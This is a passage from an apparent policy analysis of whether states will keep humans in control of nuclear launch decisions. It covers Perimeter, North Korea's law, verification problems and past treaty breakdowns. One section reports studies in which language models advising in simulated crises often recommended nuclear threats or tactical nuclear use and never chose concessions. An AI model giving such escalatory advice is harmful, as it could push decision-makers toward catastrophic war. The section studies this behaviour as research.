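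Agreements can also deepen without stronger enforcement if states' goals change. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and governments have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they point out that nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose.

So far, more states have promised human control, but the promise has not become much more demanding. The later statements by China, India and Russia are all less detailed than the allied statement of 2022. Agreements with many members tend to require less. Britain, France and the United States could instead define human control strictly among themselves. That might mean more than another general declaration, but the three would then be accepting limits that the other six nuclear-armed states were not.

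### Lasting because it asks for little

If the sceptic is right, the present regime could last for decades. No government has much reason to break a promise that barely constrains it, and a government that wanted more automation could reinterpret the promise instead. Vagueness might even slow the collapse that the pessimist fears, because a state that cannot prove that a rival broke its promise has no public grounds to respond.

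A promise that permits almost anything would do little to reassure a rival's generals, who would plan for what they suspected the other side had built. Two countries could race to automate warning and planning while both truthfully said they had kept their promises.

The sceptic's case is weaker on launch authority. Most of the promises do rule out a machine that launches by itself, such as Lowther and McGiffin's system in automatic mode. More importantly, a promise's depth depends on what a state would do without it, and that can change while the wording stays the same. If a rival learned to track American submarines, keeping a human in the loop could mean giving up something the US military badly wanted. The promise would then be deep, and by Downs and colleagues' reasoning it would need enforcement to survive, but nobody has created any.

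## Whether automating nuclear decisions brings an advantage

A government gives up little by promising human control if a machine would do the job no better. Writers on automation say it could make a response faster, retaliation more certain, and threats more believable to an enemy. In the model of nine states, these gains make up the military benefit that a government weighs against expense and accidents. Their size depends heavily on which state is automating and which step it hands over to a machine.

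### What a faster machine would save

On Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, the US president must decide by about minute 17. Software that rated the threat within seconds, instead of by minute four, could give him perhaps three more minutes to think. It could not shorten the time officials need to reach him, or make the ground radars pick up the missiles before minute ten. This gain requires only decision support, since the president would still make the decision.

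Leaving the president out would save more time in theory. A machine could fire at minute two, but only on satellite data, without a second kind of sensor to guard against a fault in the first. If it waited for radar data, it could fire at minute ten at the earliest, seven minutes before the deadline for a human decision. Those seven minutes would bring little advantage, because the land-based missiles would leave before the first warheads arrived even if they waited for the president's order.

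Countries with less warning have a stronger case for automation. Nobody can brief a leader in the 30 to 45 seconds that the Pakistani adviser described, though a machine could react in that time. But even Pakistan would need such a machine only if it insisted on firing before the incoming missile landed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that AI's speed in processing warning data matters less against an enemy with a small arsenal, because there is less data.

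Speed can also make errors harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Share prices recovered, but as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its planners feared a decapitation strike. Podvig (2026), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that from the early 1970s Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. This plan required a way to send a launch order even if Moscow had been destroyed.

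The process began when early-warning sensors indicated an attack. The leadership could then issue a *preliminary command*, which allowed command posts to transmit a launch order later but did not itself launch anything. Officers in protected posts waited for that order. If it never came, they could send it themselves, but only if they had lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The system checked for explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.

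Perimeter was one of several ways to deliver the launch order. Its missiles carried radio equipment instead of warheads and broadcast the order as they flew over the country. Surviving missiles in silos would then launch without action by their crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. The system entered service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, an article by the exiled Russian opposition figure Khodorkovsky (2026).

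Launch from the silos was therefore automatic, but people in the bunker still made the decision. Some Soviet officials wanted to go further. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under that proposal, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the enemy it had done so. The Soviet Union did not adopt the idea, which closely resembles the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States decades later.

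The human steps were useful at least once. In the 1970s, the missile forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error.

### What Russia has now

In September 2026, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, a Danish investigation with two other outlets, described a large upgrade to a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

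Podvig accepts the evidence of an upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never switched the system off. One of the outlets found a poster on the history of the military unit at the bunker, and it shows that the site has been operating for some time. Podvig thinks the work probably expanded the bunker's capabilities, but sees no sign that its function has changed.

Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade after 2005, wrote that the system can now run in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. An officer in the bunker still makes the final decision in automated mode, but in automatic mode the sequence runs to the end once the leadership has switched it on and the conditions are met. Podvig replies that this capability existed in the 1980s too, and Khodorkovsky cites him as saying that no document shows the Soviet system ever running in automatic mode. Russia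 therefore probably has the equipment to retaliate without a final human decision, but outsiders do not know whether Russia would use it that way.

Podvig doubts that the last decision matters much, because a wire could do the job of an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on. He worries more about the earlier steps, when people or machines assess the warning data and the leadership issues the preliminary command. His argument is convincing if the officer simply obeys the light. But most of the officers who received the mistaken command in the 1970s did not simply obey it, while an automated system would have carried it out.

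Assured retaliation can also let a leader wait for proof of an attack instead of firing on a warning, because he is confident that his forces will respond even if he is killed. An enemy who knows that retaliation is assured has less reason to strike. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar case for automated retaliation, but reports a consensus among the nuclear powers that the risk of accidental war outweighs any such benefit.

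Most of Perimeter's benefit came from deep bunkers, backup radio links and officers with authority to act, none of which requires AI. A country with submarines hidden at sea already has much of the same assurance that it could retaliate. Automation should help most when a government has few weapons, a single decision-maker and enemies who openly plan to kill him, as in North Korea.

### What North Korea's law provides

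A law on nuclear forces that North Korea adopted in September 2022 confirms Kim Jong Un's sole authority over nuclear use. But the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes a new provision that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control system. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

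"Automatically" could equally describe officers carrying out standing orders after Kim's death or a computer launching the missiles, since the quoted provision mentions no machine. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, a news report from the time, raises the possibility that Kim would delegate launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis. If that is what the law means, North Korea has done roughly what Eisenhower did and has not abandoned human control.

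The trigger in North Korea's law is more troubling than the word "automatically". It requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger", which a conventional strike could do, whereas Soviet officers needed both a loss of contact and confirmation of an attack. South Korea has a plan, called Kill Chain, to hit North Korean missiles and leaders before a launch, and Kim cited it when the law passed. Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* links the provision to his fear of a strike on the leadership.

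The vagueness may be deliberate. Chad O'Carroll, who founded the website NK News, suggested that the aim was to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a much wider range of actions. North Korea can get that effect from the wording of a law, whether or not it has built an automated system. Its revised constitution, published online in November 2026, further strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

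### An experiment on automated threats

Nuclear threats against a country that can retaliate are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would persuade India to accept the result, but India fought back. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car should win, because his opponent can see that he can no longer swerve. An automated launch system might work the same way, because it could carry out a threat that a leader would abandon at the last moment.

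To test this, they asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

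Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing it, a measure of their willingness to back down. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed that statement from the later two studies because a real system might allow someone to override it.

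| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
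| Willingness to back down | 20 per cent strongly opposed intervening with automation, 10.9 per cent without | Slightly higher with automation, but not statistically significant | Support for intervening about 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

The results only partly support the theory. Automation made the public in both studies more likely to believe the threat, but it clearly changed what people wanted to do only in the first study. Members of parliament became more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable, although in the theory people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and so wanted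 to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine.

The effects were also modest. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants still supported intervening, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to backfire by making people more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending, but found no significant effect on either. They suggest that any Russian nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

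In a real crisis, NATO governments would have to work out whether the system existed, whether it was switched on and whether Putin could secretly switch it off. In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirmed that it was switched on but did not say whether he could secretly switch it off. The participants were answering a survey, and most members of parliament would have little say in such a decision. Schwartz and Horowitz tested only one scenario in one country and leave open how uncertainty about the system would change the results.

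Even so, the experiment is the best available evidence that automation might bring an advantage. It is worrying because automation would mainly benefit a government that wants to seize territory and keep others from helping the victim. A government that only wants to deter a nuclear attack on itself gains less, since its threat to retaliate is already believable. An automated threat, like automatic retaliation, works only if the enemy knows about it.

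### False alarms and too much trust

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a computer error and did not report it as an attack. If he had, the Soviet leadership might have ordered retaliation. Podvig cautions that the episode is more complicated than people usually think, but it shows that a person can catch an error that the warning system missed.

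An officer may be right to doubt even a good system, because most of its alarms could be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm. Even if the system never missed a real attack, about ten in every eleven alarms would be false. A machine that fired at every alarm would have about a 26 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake within 30 years. Programmers could program the machine with an estimate of how rare attacks are, but they would have to choose the figure in advance, whereas an officer can revise it in light of the day's news.

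A state could leave the automatic mode off except in a crisis, as in the Soviet proposal. That would greatly shorten the time in which a false alarm could cause a launch. But in a crisis, bombers disperse, rivals jam each other's communications, and an attack becomes plausible enough for leaders to believe a false report.

Keeping a person in the loop does not fully solve the problem. Petrov knew his system was new and unreliable, but an officer who had watched a far better system give correct readings for ten years might trust it when it was wrong. People can also trust software less than they should, which a speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes as algorithm aversion. A state could then pay for a better warning system and ignore it when it was right.

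AI advice can also worsen a leader's judgement. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that such advice could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information during a crisis.

Hacking is a further risk. A third country or a terrorist group might feed false data into an automated system to start a war between its enemies. A rival might try to stop the system from retaliating, and if it succeeded, the state would lose the guaranteed response it had automated to get.

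The loss of political control is harder to measure. A leader who has handed over the decision cannot accept a late offer, limit the response or notice that the attack was a single stray missile. This is one reason leaders are so reluctant to delegate. Automated threats work only because they remove these choices, so a state that keeps an easy way to reverse the decision gives up some of the benefit.

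### How language models behave in nuclear crises

No government is known to be planning to let a chatbot launch nuclear weapons. But Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that strategists already use such models for advice. Researchers have therefore begun to test what the models would recommend.

The newest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In each of these, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

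The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of escalation responses, but recommended threatening to use them much more often. The combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. It averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference between countries may reflect sound advice, since their nuclear doctrines differ.

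A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who received one recommendation would not know that asking again might have produced a different one. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Google's Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

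Models chose nuclear weapons far more often in an earlier study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated crises, with both sides choosing their moves at the same time. Anthropic's Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. None picked any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

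GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference, but nuclear commands face deadlines too.

The gap between the two studies suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the model. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a long contest, while Jensen and colleagues' models played advisers answering a single multiple-choice question. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller exercise. Its models avoided war in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only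 a few times and say they cannot yet tell which feature of a game causes escalation.

Neither large study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so the results cannot show that AI advice is worse than human advice. They do suggest that a government could, perhaps unintentionally, change the advice considerably by changing a few words in the models' instructions.

### A crisis between unlike systems

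Suppose Russia and the United States confront each other over the Baltic. Russia announces that it has switched its retaliation system to automatic, while the United States still relies on a human decision. Russian missiles take as long to reach America as before, so the president has the same few minutes to respond to an attack.

Automation gives both sides less time to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes by accident at a Russian base while a cyberattack has cut communications with Moscow. An officer in the bunker might wonder why only one weapon had gone off, but an automatic system that followed Perimeter's launch conditions could launch. American commanders would have to be much more careful about attacking Russian communications, even in a conventional war. Russia would gain some protection from this caution, but only by making an accident more dangerous for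 both countries.

An automated retaliation system should reduce Moscow's fear of a first strike, because killing the Russian leadership would no longer prevent retaliation. It would give Washington no new reason to fear a deliberate surprise attack. Washington would worry about the system itself, but striking first would trigger it, so the US might secretly try to disable it instead. If Russia detected the attempt, it would probably think an attack had begun.

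The situation would be much worse if the Russian system fired on a warning instead of waiting for explosions. A faulty Russian satellite could then cause a launch that destroys American cities. The United States would have good reason to keep its bombers on the ground and cancel missile tests to avoid triggering the system. But if it believed a mistaken launch was imminent, it might attack first to destroy as many Russian missiles as it could. The United States would then have the stronger motive to strike first, even though it was the state showing restraint.

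Copying Russia would not help the United States much. It would not make Russian missiles slower, and American submarines can already retaliate after an attack on Washington. Suppose automation raised the chance of successful retaliation from 95 to 99 per cent. Few attackers would take the risk at 95 per cent and be put off at 99. The second machine would also bring its own errors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake during the crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would rise from 1 per cent to almost 2. It could rise further if each system treated the other's preparations as signs of an attack. (These numbers are invented too.)

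Copying Russia's automated system would not cancel out Russia's bargaining advantage either. If Russia truly cannot switch its system off, an American one would leave neither side able to back down. But if Russia can switch it off, its threat is weaker than it looked, and the United States can resist without automating. In a game of chicken, the advantage goes to the driver who throws away his steering wheel first, so both governments have a reason to have an automatic mode ready before a crisis and to hurry to switch it on when one begins.

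A state with a small arsenal and no secure submarines might see more advantage in automation. If automation raised its chance of retaliating from 30 to 90 per cent, that could deter an attack the state would otherwise have invited. The pressure to copy other states' automation therefore falls mainly on vulnerable states. Putting more missiles on mobile launchers might relieve that pressure at less risk. Su and colleagues warn that a state afraid of falling behind might instead adopt launch on warning, which promises of human control do not forbid.

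## Whether a breach could be seen and proved

In the nine-state model, every government knows how many others have defected, but real governments might not. Danwatch's investigators found out how much cable and steel the Russian military bought for its command bunker, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the equipment inside would run in automatic mode. A state that changed only the software on computers it already owned would leave even less evidence.

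### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspectors cannot measure a warning program the way they can measure neutrons from a missile. Researchers are working on methods to trace how AI models reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

Even a perfect inspection method would cover only the copy inspectors saw. A missile takes a long time to build and is hard to move unseen, whereas an engineer can copy a program in minutes and replace it the day after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check later that nobody had altered it, but they could not rule out a different version on a machine they had never visited.

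The most important change may be tiny. A single setting could determine whether a launch order lapses or goes out when the leader does not respond, which is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The officers and their consoles would look the same either way. Humans could also lose some control without any change to the software. If warning officers stopped questioning the model's ratings, inspectors would still find an officer at every desk.

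Permitted uses make violations harder to find. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want arms control to limit the valuable civilian ones. A model that summarises maintenance reports might rank strike options if given different instructions. Without an agreed definition of human control, inspectors would not know what counted as a violation.

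### What inspection gives away

A state that is complying with an arms control deal could still have good reason to keep inspectors out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. For the deal to hold, monitoring must be close enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats, but must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces.

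Inspections must be open enough to detect a breach without showing an adversary how to disable the inspected state's forces. If the minimum openness needed for detection is higher than the maximum that state can safely allow, no deal is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting an automated Russian launch system within a year. Moscow might believe that any inspection offering more than a 30 per cent chance would also show the Americans how to disable its retaliation. The two governments would then fail to agree even if both were sincere.

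Coe and Vaynman conclude that states fail to agree because inspection would also expose other secrets kept in the same places. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The two states could agree on as much inspection as they needed, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the building of large warships, because spies could count them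 without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

Nuclear command is a very bad case on both requirements. Because its software is easy to alter, detecting a breach would take more inspection, but the secrets around it limit how much inspection states can allow. Inspectors who examined a warning program would learn which alerts it discards, and so how to disguise an attack as something it ignores, such as a forest fire. Tracing the path of a launch order would show them which links to cut. In the United States they might also learn about conventional operations. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for a combined command network, known as JADC2, includes integrating nuclear command into it.

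How much monitoring a state needs depends on how much its rival would gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Russia and the United States have little to gain from automated launch because of their submarines, so each might accept fairly weak evidence of the other's restraint. The rivals of a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal would want closer inspection, but that country could safely allow less, because its weapons may survive an attack only if nobody knows where they are.

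### How delay weakens reciprocity

States that cannot inspect each other can still threaten to respond in kind, but the threat deters less if they are slow to notice a breach. Suppose two states decide in each round whether to hold back or automate. A state that automates while its rival holds back gets 5, the temptation payoff. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both automate. A government's patience, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round relative to the present one.

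If one state starts to cheat, its rival notices after L rounds and then automates permanently. The cheater receives 5 in each of the first L rounds and 1 in every round after that. Adding up all future rounds, with later ones counting for less, gives these totals:

Restraint: 3 / (1 − δ)

Cheating: [5 × (1 − δ^L) + 1 × δ^L] / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, or δ^L ≥ 0.5. For any payoffs in the same order, the condition is:

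δ^L ≥ (temptation − mutual restraint) / (temptation − mutual defection)

The table shows how quickly delay weakens the threat. The last column is for a government with a δ of 0.8, which would get a total of 15 from restraint.

| Rounds before the rival notices (L) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Total from cheating if δ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 18.4 |
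| 10 | 0.93 | 22.9 |

This government would keep its promise if its rival needed three rounds to notice a breach, but not if the rival needed five. A leader who expected to lose power or fight a war soon would care less about later rounds (a lower δ) and might cheat even if he expected his rival to notice quickly.

Delay matters less when the temptation to cheat is smaller. If the payoff from cheating were 3.5 instead of 5, a δ of 0.72 would be enough to sustain restraint even with a delay of five rounds. This is another reason to expect more restraint from states with secure submarines, since they have less to gain from cheating.

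L includes the time it takes to spot something odd and the time officials then need to work out what it means, convince their own leaders and decide what to do. NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, better sensors would shorten only part of the delay.

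Governments could also respond to a suspected breach sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then punish some states that had done nothing wrong. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false alarm. Real monitoring makes both kinds of error. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a mistaken accusation led to permanent retaliation, restraint would be more likely than not to collapse within 14 years, even if nobody cheated. A milder punishment would do less harm when mistaken, but it would also deter less.

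### The dispute over a Chinese nuclear test

A breach can be hard to prove even with a worldwide monitoring network, as a current argument about nuclear testing shows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and 179 ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But it cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

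Countries have mostly behaved as though the treaty were in force. They have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's monitoring network already has 307 working facilities, which detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

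On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating the test ban. DiNanno said China had also prepared for tests with yields equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. He alleged that it had hidden its testing by *decoupling*, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

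Eleven days later another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from the area of China's main test site, Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic data (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

The organisation that runs the monitoring network confirmed part of this, reporting that its system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data alone could not show what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a wave pattern that can indicate an explosion. Earthquakes can also produce this pattern, and the two causes are especially hard to distinguish when only one good station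 has recorded the waves. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* explains that satellite images from before and after the date did not settle the matter either.

The monitors therefore detected the event but could not identify it, and decoupling, or setting off an explosion in a cavity to muffle it, makes identification harder. In the most effective case on record, a cavity in a salt dome reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 70. A US National Academies report that Liang cites puts the factor at 20 to 40 in rock. A 300-ton explosion could look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in rock. The geology of Lop Nur is disputed. CSIS describes the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling, while Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite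 and other rock.

In October 2026 the United States repeated its accusations and called the norm against testing an illusion. China's disarmament ambassador told the UN the same month that nobody must challenge the consensus on the test ban, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). The American statement goes well beyond the published evidence. If China did carry out the test, its tiny hidden explosion would show that a major power had cheated, but it would not explain why there have been almost no large tests since the 1990s.

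### What an unproved accusation does

The accusation has not ended the moratorium, though it may have made it easier to abandon. In October 2025, months before the accusation became public, President Trump announced that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before describing the alleged Chinese tests. If the accusation is true, a US test would be a response to a violation; otherwise, the United States would be the first to break a restraint that China had kept. Other governments cannot tell which is the case. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a Polish analysis, notes that none of them had confirmed the accusation.

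Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, told reporters in April that if any nation tested, others would follow in a "spiral" that might never stop (Newsday, 2026). As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the ban, probably partly out of self-interest. The United States has carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, and experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that a return to full testing would give other countries a chance to catch up. Washington can therefore believe that China cheated and still consider it a mistake to do the same.

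The United States has also looked for better evidence. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to make hidden nuclear tests easier to spot. Chinese and US officials have met quietly to discuss the allegations and have talked about visiting each other's nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

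More than five and a half years passed between the tremor and the public charge. If each round in the model lasts a year and the charge came in the sixth, restraint would require a δ of 0.89. US intelligence may well have suspected a test much earlier, but a private suspicion does not damage the suspected state's standing with other countries.

Governments sometimes keep such suspicions private for good reason. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Carnegie and Carson on a "disclosure dilemma". A state that publishes evidence of a violation may reveal how it got the evidence, which makes the next violation harder to detect. Publishing may also make other states less willing to comply, by showing them that someone has cheated. For AI in nuclear command, the best evidence would probably come from a spy or an intercepted message, and a government that published either could lose its source.

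Missing evidence can also add to suspicion. Before the 2003 war, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had little direct evidence, but this did not surprise them because Iraq had hidden such programmes before. The argument about decoupling is similar, because a well-hidden test would produce a weak signal. A general who believes that China has secretly automated its launch decisions could likewise explain the absence of any sign by saying that software leaves none.

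In the nine-state model, a false belief of this kind could start the whole cascade. Suppose State A is as cautious as State B, with an a of −6, so that neither would automate first. B's total loss from automating is 2 while every other state holds back. If B thinks there is a probability q that A has secretly defected, that loss falls to 2 − q and the pressure on B rises to 3q. B therefore defects once q exceeds 1/2. A, which had not defected, now faces 3 units of pressure from B's defection against a loss of 1, so it automates too. C then follows for the same reasons as before, and so do the other six states.

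The accusation against A would look correct afterwards, because A would by then have an automated system. Historians might have trouble establishing that the system came after the accusation.

### Which breaches might still come to light

Some AI-related breaches would leave traces that other states could find without inspectors. Procurement is the easiest place to look, because armed forces need money, contractors and equipment. The JADC2 strategy, for example, is a public document. Such records usually show what a military is buying and why, but not how much its officers will rely on it.

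Exercises could reveal more, because rivals can watch nuclear units move and try to intercept their messages. If launch orders regularly went out within seconds of a simulated warning, analysts could infer that nobody had weighed the decision. But the exercise might be scripted, and officers who know what is coming can also respond very quickly. A state could also keep its automatic mode off whenever it expected others to be watching.

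Leaks depend heavily on luck. The United States discovered hidden parts of Iraq's weapons programmes, including most of its work on biological weapons, only after Saddam's son-in-law defected because of a family quarrel. Software projects involve many people who might talk, and Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies are driving AI development, whereas government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons. But an engineer at an American company could go to a newspaper much more safely than one in North Korea, who would be risking his life and probably his family's.

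Secret intelligence might fill some of the gaps, but so far it has given the public little certainty. The News (2026), reporting on SIPRI's latest yearbook, writes that AI in nuclear command is "believed" to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring.

| Possible breach | Where signs might appear | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Software can launch without a person | A public threat, new links to launchers, very fast exercises, leaks | Whether the automatic mode is on, and whether a leader can switch it off |
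| A launch goes ahead unless the leader cancels it | Leaks from designers or staff, intercepted instructions | Which setting would apply in a crisis |
| AI recommends a single strike | Leaks, training materials | Whether the leader seriously considers alternatives |
| AI rates or filters warnings | Contracts, budgets, official testimony | How often officers overrule it |

A government that automates launch as a deterrent has to announce it. But limit-testing would be much harder to prove, because most of the evidence would be about how people use a tool they are allowed to have.

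Breaches would also be easier to detect in some countries than in others. American officials publish strategies and answer questions in Congress, so Russia and China can build a case against the United States largely from public documents. To accuse either of them, the United States would have to rely much more on secret sources that it may not want to reveal.

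## What happened when states left or broke earlier agreements

A government that learns of a breach still has to decide whether to answer it in kind. Five cases involving different weapons cover most of the ways states can divide over a restraint. Japan openly left a naval treaty in the 1930s. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. Russia and the United States gave up a missile treaty after years of accusations. Syria used chemical weapons, which almost every other country had renounced. Five countries near Russia abandoned a ban on landmines that Russia had never joined.

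These cases allow a rough test of whether restraint fails when a direct rival defects and the weapon matters militarily, and whether it survives when the weapon is of little use or most of the world condemns it.

### Japan and the battleship limits

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total battleship tonnage of five navies. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Under Article XXIII, any of the five countries could give two years' notice of leaving, and notice from one ended the treaty for all.

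Japan's navy resented its lower limit and wanted parity. The Japanese government gave notice on December 29, 1934, so the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan walked out of talks on a replacement treaty in January 1936.

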